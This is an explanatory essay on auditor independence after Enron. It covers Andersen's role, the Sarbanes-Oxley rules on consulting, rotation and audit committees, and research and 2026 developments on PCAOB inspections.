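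If the Senate subcommittee's date is right, however, Bass was still in the group when Enron set up the Raptors in 2000, so removing him could have affected only later decisions, such as the rescue of the Raptors at the end of March 2001. Andersen had been able to ignore him well before then. Not everyone regards him as a hero, either. The Texas licensing board later took away his licence for violating professional standards in his audits, according to AP's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*.

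Enron's audit committee was supposed to make sure that Andersen was independent. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, rarely spoke to the auditors outside formal meetings, and none of the members interviewed had ever telephoned them. A senator asked Jaedicke whether he had known any auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and that auditors who did so "would not last very long".

### The shredding, the conviction and the reversal

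On October 12, 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses, a lawyer at Andersen's Chicago headquarters reminded the Houston office of the firm's policy on keeping and discarding documents. The SEC then opened an inquiry into Enron. According to Andersen, Duncan responded by calling a meeting on October 23 to organize an "expedited effort" to dispose of Enron documents. The firm fired him in January. Fox News reported that Duncan told investigators the lawyer's message had prompted the disposal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*, Bass testified at the trial that he had not taken an October 10 talk about the policy as an order to shred.

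The Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstructing justice on March 14, 2002. Accountancy Age's *One-in-ten audit clients have left Andersen* reported that the firm's audit clients fell from 2,300 to 2,052 after the charge but before the verdict. Talks on merging Andersen's foreign partnerships with those of its rival KPMG collapsed at the start of April. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it gave up auditing listed companies that summer.

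The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction on May 31, 2005. The law it was convicted under made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone at Andersen knew they were doing wrong. The Court held that the law required such knowledge, as the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains.

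The Court overturned Andersen's conviction without finding the firm innocent. *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen Conviction* (Oldham, 2005) describes the grounds as narrow and notes that the justices sent the case back for a possible new trial, which never took place. The charge concerned only the documents, so the justices had no reason to judge the audits. Neither the conviction nor the reversal is evidence about why Andersen approved Enron's accounts.

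### Were the consulting fees to blame?

The Senate subcommittee thought consulting had compromised Andersen, and recommended that companies stop buying it from their auditors. Consulting increases the income an auditor would lose if the client left, and it can leave the auditor checking its own work. More than half of Andersen's fees from Enron came from consulting. Andersen charged about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors, including advice on how to build them, so an Andersen auditor who rejected the Raptors would have had to tell Enron that Andersen's own advice was wrong.

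The argument about income is the weaker of the two. Without any consulting, Enron would still have paid Andersen about $25 million a year, and a partner afraid of losing $52 million would probably be afraid of losing $25 million too. The problem of checking one's own work does not depend on the size of the fee. The Raptor work cost little by Enron's standards but still gave Andersen a stake in defending the result. A rule that capped consulting as a share of total fees could easily have allowed that work.

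Andersen's Andrews admitted one error of judgment but said that Enron had withheld critical information about other partnerships. The best support for this claim is Chewco, which Enron used from 1997 to keep another partnership's debt off its books. To qualify, Chewco needed $11.49 million of outside money at risk. Barclays supplied nearly all of it but required about $6.6 million in cash reserves as security, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*. That cash came from the partnership whose debt Enron was keeping off its books. An auditor who didn't know about the reserves could have believed that Chewco passed the test. When Enron corrected the accounting, it cut its net income for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million.

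Deception can't explain all of Andersen's failures. Andersen conceded that it had simply misapplied the rules to an earlier Fastow deal, inflating Enron's net income by $103 million. The Raptors did more damage than either deal, and Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen's accountants were in a position to understand all of the Raptors' critical features.

The accounting rules were also partly to blame. They let a company keep an entity's debts off its books when outsiders had put up as little as 3% of the money, and they gave limited guidance on unusual deals. Even so, the Raptors appear to have broken several rules, including the principle that a company generally can't count a rise in its own share price as profit. Unclear rules also leave room for the kind of unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues found, and Enron had many ambiguous cases.

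The suspected causes were all present at Enron: the consulting, the large audit fee, the long relationship, the misleading executives and the loose rules. To separate their effects, we would need to look at two groups on which the Senate held no hearings: similar companies that bought no consulting from their auditors, and companies that bought as much as Enron did but published sound accounts.

*Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* compares Andersen's Houston clients with Houston companies that used other large auditors, and finds that Andersen's clients were slower to reflect bad news in their earnings. The trouble may therefore have extended beyond Enron, but a lenient office, heavy consulting or unusually aggressive clients could each produce this pattern. Congress still acted on the consulting explanation in 2002, barring auditors from selling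 many other services to the companies they audit.

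## Did the Sarbanes-Oxley independence rules make audits more accurate?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. The act created new criminal penalties and a board to inspect auditors. It also included independence rules, which were meant to weaken the ties between auditors and the managers whose accounts they check. The SEC specified the details of these rules in 2003, in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*.

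| Matter | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Non-audit services (consulting, tax and other work sold to an audit client) | The SEC restricted some of them | A ban on a list of services, including bookkeeping, designing accounting systems, valuations and running the client's internal audit |
| Approving the work that remains legal | Usually managers | The audit committee of the board, in advance |
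| Lead partner on an audit | Normally off after seven years, back after two | Off after five years, back after five |
| Auditor joining the client in a senior financial job | No compulsory wait | One year, or the firm can't do the audit |
| Hiring and dismissing the auditor | Often managers in practice | An audit committee made up only of independent directors |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the power to choose and dismiss the auditor from a company's managers to its directors. The company still pays the auditor and holds the evidence the audit relies on. Congress also considered forcing companies to change audit firms every few years, but it only ordered a study.

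Several of these rules tightened older ones. The SEC had already limited auditors' consulting for audit clients in 2000, with *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, and the profession had rotated audit partners since the 1970s. Comparing audits before and after 2002 therefore tests stricter rules against looser ones, and provides little evidence about what would happen with no rules.

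### How researchers grade an audit

Nobody can observe an auditor's independence directly, and almost every published opinion is clean, so researchers have to infer audit quality from other signs.

| Measure | Sign of a poor audit | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals | Profit differs from cash by more than a model predicts | Fast growth can have the same effect |
| Restatements | The company later corrects its accounts | Somebody has to find the error first |
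| Going-concern opinions | The auditor doesn't warn that a struggling company may fail | Few companies fail, and a warning can itself scare off lenders |
| Audit adjustments | The auditor rarely makes the company change its draft accounts | A careful company needs few changes |
| Inspection findings | Inspectors think the auditor had too little evidence | The accounts may be right anyway |

Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet turned into cash. A company that reports a $10 million profit and takes in $4 million of cash has $6 million of accruals. If a statistical model predicts $4 million of accruals based on the company's sales growth and equipment, the other $2 million are called discretionary. They might mean that managers overstated profit and the auditor allowed it, or that the model leaves out relevant facts about the business.

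The restatement rate can rise even when audits improve, although restatements look like more solid evidence because the company has admitted an error. The rate is the share of accounts with an error that the auditor missed, multiplied by the chance that somebody finds it later. If 10% of accounts contain such an error and half of the errors are found, 5% of companies restate. If a reform then cuts the share of accounts with missed errors to 8%, but also makes everyone look harder so that 70% of the errors are found, restatements rise to 5.6%.

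The measures can also move in opposite directions for years. Christina Ho, a former member of the board that inspects auditors, pointed out in 2026 that inspectors had found more deficient audits even as restatements fell over the past decade, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). She thinks the inspectors care too much about paperwork. They may also be catching poor audits of accounts that happened to be right, as when an auditor never confirms a bank balance but the money is there.

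### Did consulting spoil the audit?

Congress meant the ban to address both worries about Andersen's consulting for Enron, that the auditor had extra income at stake and that it was checking its own work. The SEC added a rule that a firm is not independent if it pays an audit partner for selling other services to the companies that partner audits.

Researchers could not test these worries on many companies until 2001, when the SEC's new rules made companies publish what they paid their auditors. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used these figures for just over 3,000 companies. Those that paid more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Their share prices also fell slightly when they disclosed the fees.

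The same study also found that companies with higher audit fees had smaller accruals and fewer suspiciously good results. This weakens its support for the ban, because an auditor afraid of losing income should fear losing either kind of fee. However, higher audit fees may pay for more work, which could hide any harm from dependence on the client.

Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew challenged the accruals result in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). Fast-growing companies tend to have unusual accruals and may also need a lot of consulting, so they adjusted for each company's performance. They also separated accruals that raised profit from those that lowered it. Companies that bought a lot of non-audit services had no more profit-raising accruals than other companies. The link remained only for accruals that lowered profit, which is not what we would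 expect if auditors were letting clients overstate their profits. They also found no link between buying non-audit services and meeting analysts' forecasts.

Going-concern opinions offer a more direct test, because managers want to avoid them and the auditor alone decides whether to give one. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied 1,158 financially distressed companies in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002). Auditors gave 96 of them a first going-concern opinion. Companies that bought more non-audit services were no less likely to get one, and the size of the audit fee made no difference either.

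With only 96 warnings, however, a moderate effect could go unnoticed. If we split the companies into two halves, heavy and light buyers of consulting, chance alone could produce a gap of about three percentage points between their warning rates, and the average rate is only 8%. The result is good evidence that consulting doesn't usually keep auditors from issuing warnings, but it can't rule out that it stops some of them.

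Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, came closest to testing the list of services that Congress banned. They obtained fee data for 1995 to 2000 that showed what kinds of work each company had bought from its auditor. The sample included 382 companies that restated their accounts and 443 similar companies that did not, according to *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*. Companies that paid their auditors to design financial systems or run internal audits, both of which the Act banned, were not significantly more likely to restate. Companies that bought tax services, which the Act left legal, restated less often. The one worrying result was a link between restatements and unspecified services.

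The tax result doesn't necessarily mean that tax work improves audits. An auditor who prepares a company's tax return learns things that help with the audit, but companies that plan their taxes carefully may also keep better books. All of these studies have this problem, because companies chose how much consulting to buy.

These studies also cannot detect a bias that all auditors share equally, however large it is, because they compare auditors with large consulting fees to auditors with small ones. Both groups depend on the client for the audit fee, and in experiments by Bazerman and his colleagues, people favoured their client even without a consulting contract.

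Money that an auditor hopes to earn may matter more than money it already gets. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne (2014) found signs of weaker audits before the Act at companies that went on to buy more non-audit services from their auditor. The pattern disappeared after the Act. This is some of the better evidence that the ban helped, and it fits Enron, where Andersen's partners hoped to nearly double their fees.

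The ban changed what auditors sell. Non-audit work fell from about half of fees in the data for 2000 to 18% by 2021, according to *Auditor Independence*, an article in the Southern California Law Review. The remaining non-audit work includes tax advice and audits of pension plans, and much of it recurs every year.

### A new partner every five years

A partner who has worked with the same finance director for years may stop asking awkward questions. A new partner did not approve last year's accounting treatment, so has less reason to defend it. Rotation can also make the departing partner more careful, because a colleague will soon see their work.

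Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found evidence of both effects in China (*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, 2014). They used Chinese regulators' records of the changes that auditors required companies to make to their draft accounts, which outsiders almost never see. Auditors demanded changes more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. These changes are a better measure than accruals because they record what the auditor did, although a new partner might demand some out of caution or unfamiliarity.

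Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 Chinese companies and found better audits for three years after a rotation. The gain was largest in provinces where the law was weak and the audit market was not dominated by a few firms. There was no improvement where the law was more developed, so the results may not apply to the United States, where auditors face lawsuits and inspections.

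The largest American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), found little benefit from partner rotation. It used confidential data from the oversight board on 3,333 companies audited by six large firms between 2008 and 2014. The data covered 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them forced by the five-year limit. The study compared each company with itself in other years on measures including accruals, restatements, going-concern opinions, fraud scores and inspection findings. Almost none of these measures changed as a partner's term went on.

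The accruals test could detect a change of 0.07% of a company's assets per year, or $700,000 a year for a company with $1 billion of assets. It would therefore probably have detected a large decline in quality. The journal version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), reaches the same conclusion.

One measure did change, in that companies were more likely to announce a restatement in the two years after a new partner arrived. But the accounts they corrected were spread evenly over partners' terms. This suggests that partners make mistakes at much the same rate in year one and year five, and that a new partner is more likely to find earlier mistakes. This is a benefit, but it comes from having a second person look at the work, which doesn't require the first person to leave the audit for five years.

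The data can't show that five-year rotation is pointless, because every partner in the sample faced the limit. Quality might hold up for five years and decline in the eighth, in which case the rule is working. Audit firms also move some partners early. When Gipper and colleagues could find no innocent reason, such as retirement, for an early change, the preceding audit had more restatements and inspection findings. If firms remove their weakest partners early, the ones who reach year five are better than average, and that could hide a decline.

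When the lead partner rotates, total audit hours rise in the new partner's first year while the fee falls, and both trends then reverse. At large clients, the incoming partner shadows the outgoing one during the final year, so most of the learning happens before the handover. The lead partner also accounts for only about 4.5% of the hours on a typical audit, and the rest of the team can stay. Rotation therefore loses little knowledge, but it may also have little effect on the audit. CUHK Business School raises this worry about China, where the incoming and outgoing auditors often have close ties. A successor trained by the departing partner may be slow to tell colleagues that the partner made a mistake.

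### Changing the whole firm

Forcing a company to change its audit firm would end the relationship more completely. Congress asked its own auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), to study the idea. In *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the office reported that the largest American companies had kept the same auditor for 22 years on average. Most large companies and audit firms thought that a change raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years, and nearly all the large audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%. These companies and firms had an obvious interest in making such claims. The office recommended waiting to see how the Act's other rules worked.

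American data suggest that a new audit firm's early years with a company are difficult. In the 431 changes of audit firm that Gipper and colleagues studied, the new firm spent many more hours in the first year for a much lower fee, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with that first audit. The new firm was also more likely to report serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls, which could be a benefit of having someone new examine them. But most of these changes were the company's choice, and a company that drops its auditor may already be in trouble.

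Italy offers a cleaner example, because it has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. A company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for a maximum of nine years. The auditor could therefore gain a renewal by pleasing the client in the first six years, but not in the last three. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta used this difference in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016) and found that auditors became more conservative in the final term.

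This is unusually direct evidence about how the power to dismiss an auditor affects the audit, because the company, the auditor and the source of the fee all stayed the same. But by the seventh year the auditor knows the business well, so experience could explain part of the change. A conservative auditor also makes profits look lower, which means less leniency but not necessarily more accuracy.

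Cameran and three colleagues used Italian data to measure the effects of rotation in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). The outgoing firm charged about 7% more than normal in its last year. The incoming firm spent about 17% more hours than normal in its first year and charged about 16% less than its predecessor, but it recovered the discount later. The accounts were of lower quality in the incoming firm's first three years than in later ones.

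If audits are weaker in a firm's first three years with a company, forced rotation makes weak audits more common. A company that changes auditors every 22 years spends about 14% of its time in those early years. With a nine-year limit, that rises to a third. Rotation is worthwhile only if the better audits at the end of each term and any problems the new firm uncovers outweigh the additional weak years.

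In 2014 the European Union adopted a ten-year limit on how long listed companies, banks and insurers can keep the same auditor, effective from 2016. Countries may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The law also bans auditors from providing certain non-audit services to these companies and caps fees for most others at 70% of the average audit fee. Companies that had kept their auditors longest had until 2020 or 2023 to switch. Researchers can use these dates to compare companies that had to switch with those that did not yet have to. But a company that has kept its auditor for thirty years differs in many ways from one that hired its auditor recently, and each country chose its own exceptions.

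In 2011 the American oversight board again proposed requiring companies to rotate audit firms. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from imposing such a rule. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the idea.

### Directors in charge, and auditors who change sides

If auditors are lenient because managers can replace them, the rule giving the audit committee the power to hire and dismiss the auditor should matter most. But Enron had an audit committee, and it did little to keep Andersen independent.

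In *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (2002), April Klein examined 692 annual observations of large American companies from the early 1990s and found smaller abnormal accruals where the audit committee was more independent. Most of the difference was between committees with and without a majority of outside directors. She found no clear gain from making every member independent, as the Act required. Other researchers compared companies that restated their earnings in 2000 and 2001 with similar companies. They found no benefit from independence, but fewer restatements where an independent director understood finance.

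I find this plausible because an independent director who can't follow the accounting has to ask the managers or the auditor to explain it, and will usually accept the answer. The Act dealt with expertise only by making companies disclose whether the audit committee had a financial expert and, if not, why.

Managers kept some of their influence after the Act. For *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010), Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors. The auditors thought that audit committees had become more active and more expert, but many still saw management as the driving force in appointing and dismissing auditors. In *Who's Really in Charge?* (2014), Matthew Beck and Elaine Mauldin studied audit fees during the recession that began in 2007. Auditors cut their fees more at companies with powerful finance chiefs and less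 at companies with powerful audit committees. So the committee's power is real at some companies and mostly formal at others, a difference that an average across all companies would hide.

The one-year wait addresses two other problems. An auditor who hopes to work for a client may avoid upsetting it, and one who has already moved there knows how the old team tests the accounts. In *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (2004), Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found larger abnormal accruals at companies that employed a former partner of their audit firm. In *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (2005), Marshall Geiger and two colleagues found no such problem when companies hired financial executives from their audit firms. Both studies examined the effects of hiring auditors, so they provide little evidence on whether a year's delay helps. The delay would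 have made no difference at Enron, because its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had joined from Andersen about ten years before the collapse.

### One law for everybody at once

Audits may well have improved after 2002, but it is hard to credit the independence rules because other things changed at about the same time. Andersen collapsed that year and its clients had to find new auditors. Its collapse could also have made partners at other firms more careful, even without a new law. Chief executives began to certify their accounts personally, and public inspections of audit firms started soon afterwards. From 2004, auditors of larger companies also had to test financial controls. Restatements rose until 2006 and then fell, and either trend is consistent with the Act having worked.

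Researchers usually get around this by comparing companies that a rule affected a lot with companies it barely affected. Suppose the restatement rate fell from 12% to 8% among companies that had bought the banned services, and from 10% to 7% among companies that had not. The three-point fall in the second group must have other causes. If those causes affected both groups equally, the ban caused one point of the four-point fall in the first group.

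Lennox applied this approach to a later and narrower rule in *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). The oversight board had restricted some of the tax work that auditors could sell to audit clients. Affected companies bought much less tax work from their auditors, but their audits did not improve compared with those of other companies. This is better evidence than the comparisons from 2000 because the rule forced the change, but it covers only tax work, which had already looked fairly harmless.

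Even a good comparison between companies misses any effect the rules had on all of them. If the Act made all auditors more willing to argue with managers, including auditors who had never sold consulting, then audits of the comparison companies improved too, and the estimate leaves out that shared improvement. The SEC exempted some very small audit firms from partner rotation, which could provide a comparison group, but these firms audit small companies that resemble few others.

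### The rules in 2026

The rules have not stopped violations. *Auditor Independence* recounts that in 2019 the SEC accused PwC, one of the four largest audit firms, of selling prohibited services in 19 engagements for 15 companies. In 2025 the oversight board punished a former partner of BF Borgers, a firm that the SEC had shut down the year before for sham audits. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions former BF Borgers partner* reports that she had broken the rotation rule and that some of the audit procedures described to investors never took place. Replacing her with a new partner would not have helped unless someone also carried out those procedures.

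The SEC loosened the rules in 2020 to focus on relationships more likely to affect an auditor's judgement. One example it gave was a partner still paying off student loans she had taken out before joining the firm. Under the old rules, her debt could have barred colleagues in her office from auditing the lender.

Enforcement then fell. The SEC brought 10 accounting and auditing cases in 2025, down from 31 in 2024, and settlements fell from $907 million to $31 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, PCAOB audit enforcement hits multiyear lows during leadership shakeups*. The few cases that the SEC brought against auditors mostly involved independence violations, the consultancy Brattle found, but Thomson Reuters reported that these violations made up only 8% of the oversight board's actions. The board finished 28 auditing cases in 2025 before its chair left in July and five afterwards,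 by Cornerstone Research's count. A drop this sudden, during a change of leadership, is better evidence about the regulators than about the auditors. In August 2026 the SEC set up a new enforcement unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct, Gibson Dunn reported, so the number of cases may recover.

The SEC is also reviewing the independence rules. In May 2026 its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the oversight board didn't need its own, older set, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). In June he denied that the SEC wanted to weaken auditor independence, as Soyoung Ho reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (2026). He attributed the review to the spread of AI in companies and audit firms, and to private equity funds buying into accounting firms. A fund that owns part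 of an audit firm may also own companies that the firm audits, or companies that do business with those clients.

Hohl also described an audit committee chair who complained of having no choice of auditor. A multinational company realistically has four firms to choose from, including its current auditor. If two of the others sell it services that an auditor may not provide, only one firm can replace the current auditor, so the audit committee cannot easily threaten its auditor with dismissal. Strict rules on consulting can therefore undermine the power that the Act gave to directors, unless companies keep a second firm free of conflicts. Hohl said in July that the SEC would not propose changes to its independence rules before 2027, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

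## Did public inspection of auditors make audits more accurate?

From the late 1970s until 2002, large American audit firms reviewed one another. Every three years, each firm chose and paid another to examine its procedures and a sample of its audits, much as its clients chose and paid it to audit them. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2001, and a month after Enron went bankrupt, Andersen announced that it had passed the review.

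The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. In the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, Senator Paul Sarbanes describes this as a shift from "self review, peer review" to an independent outside body. The SEC appoints the board's members, and listed companies and brokers have to fund it. An audit firm can't choose, refuse to pay or dismiss its inspector, although it still supplies most of the evidence for the inspection. The firm's clients still hire and pay it.

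### What an inspector looks at

The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. George Kramer, a former lawyer at the board, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that only six firms are large enough for annual inspection. In 2025 the board inspected more than 200 firms and reviewed parts of more than 880 audits, according to *Confidence in the Capital Markets* (2026), a speech by board member George Botic.

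Inspectors mostly pick audits that look likely to contain mistakes, such as those of companies with complex accounts, and then concentrate on the hardest parts. They read the auditor's file and question the team, but they don't repeat the audit. If a company valued its unsold goods at $40 million, the inspector asks how the auditor tested that figure and whether the evidence was good enough, but doesn't recount the goods. Inspectors also examine the audit firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and monitors its auditors.

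Part I.A of the public report contains the most serious findings about individual audits, those in which, in the inspectors' view, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The report doesn't name the audited company. The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to dispute it, and can later ask the SEC to review the final version. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

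After a finding, the auditor may have to do the missing work, which sometimes reveals that the accounts were wrong. Many firms penalize the partner financially. The board can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing listed companies, but only through a separate disciplinary case. The client's directors may not hear about any of this unless they ask. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem* reports a proposal to make firms send their inspection reports to audit committees every year. The chair said he loved the idea.

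### Why it could work while the client still pays

An auditor deciding whether to be lenient weighs the client's fee against the harm to its reputation if someone finds out. Inspection makes detection more likely, because an inspector can find a bad audit while the company is still thriving, long before investors would notice.

A pay cut after a bad inspection also penalizes the right person. It gives the partner in charge a financial reason not to give in to a client, and at Andersen that partner had the most to lose by refusing Enron.

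The chance of inspection doesn't have to be high in any one year. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in the 2025 cycle. For a firm with 640 listed clients, that would be one audit in ten. If inspectors chose at random at that rate, a partner who led the same audit for five years would have a 41% chance of having it inspected at least once. The chance is higher for risky audits because inspectors look for them.

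Botic argues in *Looking to the Future* (2026) that this prospect may have done more for audit quality than anything else in the inspection program. He relies partly on a complaint from the profession that partners are so anxious about findings that they do unnecessary work. If the complaint is accurate, inspection changes what auditors do, but the extra work may still catch few errors.

### Auditors whom inspectors could not reach

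All auditors of American companies are subject to inspection, so the comparison group comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Their auditors must also register with the board, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In 2008 the board had to call off inspections in China, Switzerland and ten countries of the European Union. Switzerland agreed to joint inspections in 2011, and European countries began to follow. China refused for much longer, but inspectors were working there by 2025.

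Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that admitted American inspectors with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These differences appeared whether or not the country had its own audit regulator, so the American inspectors seem to have added something that local ones did not.

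However, countries that keep inspectors out may also differ in other ways. Many Chinese companies that had listed in the United States by merging with American shell companies were delisted or suspended in 2011 and 2012, some for fraud. That could make auditors in countries that kept inspectors out look worse for reasons unrelated to inspection. Switzerland and much of Europe were also in this group, which reduces the concern.

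Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' non-US-listed clients in 55 countries. The PCAOB has no power to inspect the audits of these clients, but the quality of those audits still improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any improvement from the threat of one. Fear of having those particular audits inspected can't explain this, so the auditors probably learned something from the inspection or changed their methods for every client.

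### Did auditors become stricter or more accurate?

More warnings suggest less leniency, but not necessarily better judgement. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox came closer to testing accuracy in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). Auditors of larger companies must give a separate opinion on financial controls, and an adverse opinion means the controls have a serious weakness.

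Inspectors' criticism of control audits varied between firms and from year to year. DeFond and Lennox used this variation to compare each firm with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all firms in the same year. When inspectors reported more problems with a firm's control audits, the firm went on to give more adverse opinions. It gave more of them to companies whose accounts contained errors at the time, so it was not simply failing more clients to please the inspectors. This is the best evidence that inspection improved accuracy as well as reducing leniency, though it covers only one kind of opinion. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that fixing the problems took real work.

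Brandon Gipper and Christian Leuz measured investors' trust instead. The more investors trust a company's accounts, the more an unexpected profit should move its share price. Suppose a company earns $1.10 a share when analysts expected $1.00. Investors who trust the figure might bid the shares up by 4%, while those who suspect managers invented half of the surprise might bid them up by only 2%.

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett 2015, published in a journal in 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspection reached a company. Trading also increased when companies filed their annual reports. The paper used differences in when inspection reached companies, which depended on who their auditor was, when it was inspected and when their financial year ended. A reform that affected every company on the same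 day can't explain why prices became more responsive first at the companies that inspection reached first. Investors evidently thought the accounts had become more reliable, but they could have been wrong, as they were about AAA mortgage securities.

Daniel Aobdia used the board's confidential records of which audits inspectors chose and what they found for *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018). After a finding, audit firms put more effort into their work, and some of the change carried over to uninspected audits. Some improvement after a finding would happen anyway, because an unusually bad audit is usually followed by a better one. This is less likely to explain the change in uninspected audits, because inspectors had not singled them out for being bad.

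All this evidence points the same way, and the studies have different weaknesses. Countries closed to inspection may have worse companies, but that can't explain why American firms changed after criticism. Nor would gullible investors explain why auditors got better at spotting weak controls. Inspection therefore probably made audits more accurate, although the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

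### Paperwork and truth

Critics, including Christina Ho, usually complain that inspectors care too much about paperwork. An auditor with a tidy file can pass an inspection despite having given a wrong opinion. CFO Brew reports a call for the board to distinguish better between genuine errors and "paperwork issues".

*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compared inspectors' findings with the signs of poor audits that researchers use. Companies whose audits drew findings were more likely to restate their accounts and to report profits just above zero. The findings therefore seem to reflect more than poor documentation. Some restatements may have occurred because an inspection led the auditor to discover an error, but the accounts in those cases were still wrong.

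It is harder to tell whether inspection is worth its cost. Companies pay higher fees for the extra audit work, and the studies don't compare those fees with the value of the errors prevented. Preventing one fraud on Enron's scale would justify a lot of unnecessary paperwork, but nobody knows how many such frauds inspection has stopped.

Inspectors look for risky audits, so the deficiency rate they find is also a poor estimate of the rate across all audits. Suppose a firm performs 100 risky audits, 40% of them deficient, and 900 ordinary ones, 10% of them deficient. The deficiency rate across all its audits is 13%. If inspectors choose 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones, they will find problems in about 33% of their sample. If they choose 14 risky and 50 ordinary ones the next year, that figure will fall to about 17%, which could be mistaken for a large improvement even if the firm's audits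 are no better.

### A sudden fall in findings

The board's public reports from August 2026 showed such a fall. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in the 2022 and 2023 cycles, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

Kramer doubts that the audits improved that much. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%, and he puts the odds of the overall drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. His calculation doesn't rule out a change in the kind of audit that inspectors chose, which he suggests Congress should ask about.

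Kramer mainly suspects that the regulators became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff, and a law firm had told auditors that there had never been a better time to challenge findings. The 2026 reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last, whereas the previous year's four reports all had the same date. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. He also asks whether the board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant, both formerly of Ernst & Young, stayed out of any dispute involving that firm. He has no direct evidence that anyone interfered, and he calls his theory speculative.

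Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the draft reports and the firms' objections are secret by law. Kramer points out that audit committees could ask their auditor what the draft report contained, since the firm is free to tell them.

### Inspecting the firm instead of the file

Demetrios (Jim) Logothetis, who became the board's chair in February 2026 after four decades as an auditor, wants inspectors to concentrate on a firm's system of quality control and use the firm's own assessments to find risky clients. In April he called changing inspections "our No. 1 priority", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Inspectors would still read individual files, partly to see whether the system worked in practice.

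He gave his reasons in June, in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* (2026). The board currently draws conclusions about a whole firm from a small sample of audits that was never meant to be representative, and it does little direct testing of the system that produced them. He argues that most bad audits result from a firm being badly run. His example is Andersen, where people who knew the right accounting answer could not get the firm to follow it.

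Botic also wants more attention to quality control, but he warns against reviewing far fewer audits before anyone knows whether those reviews made auditors careful. Logothetis has said the new approach could mean inspecting more files, which would address much of his concern.

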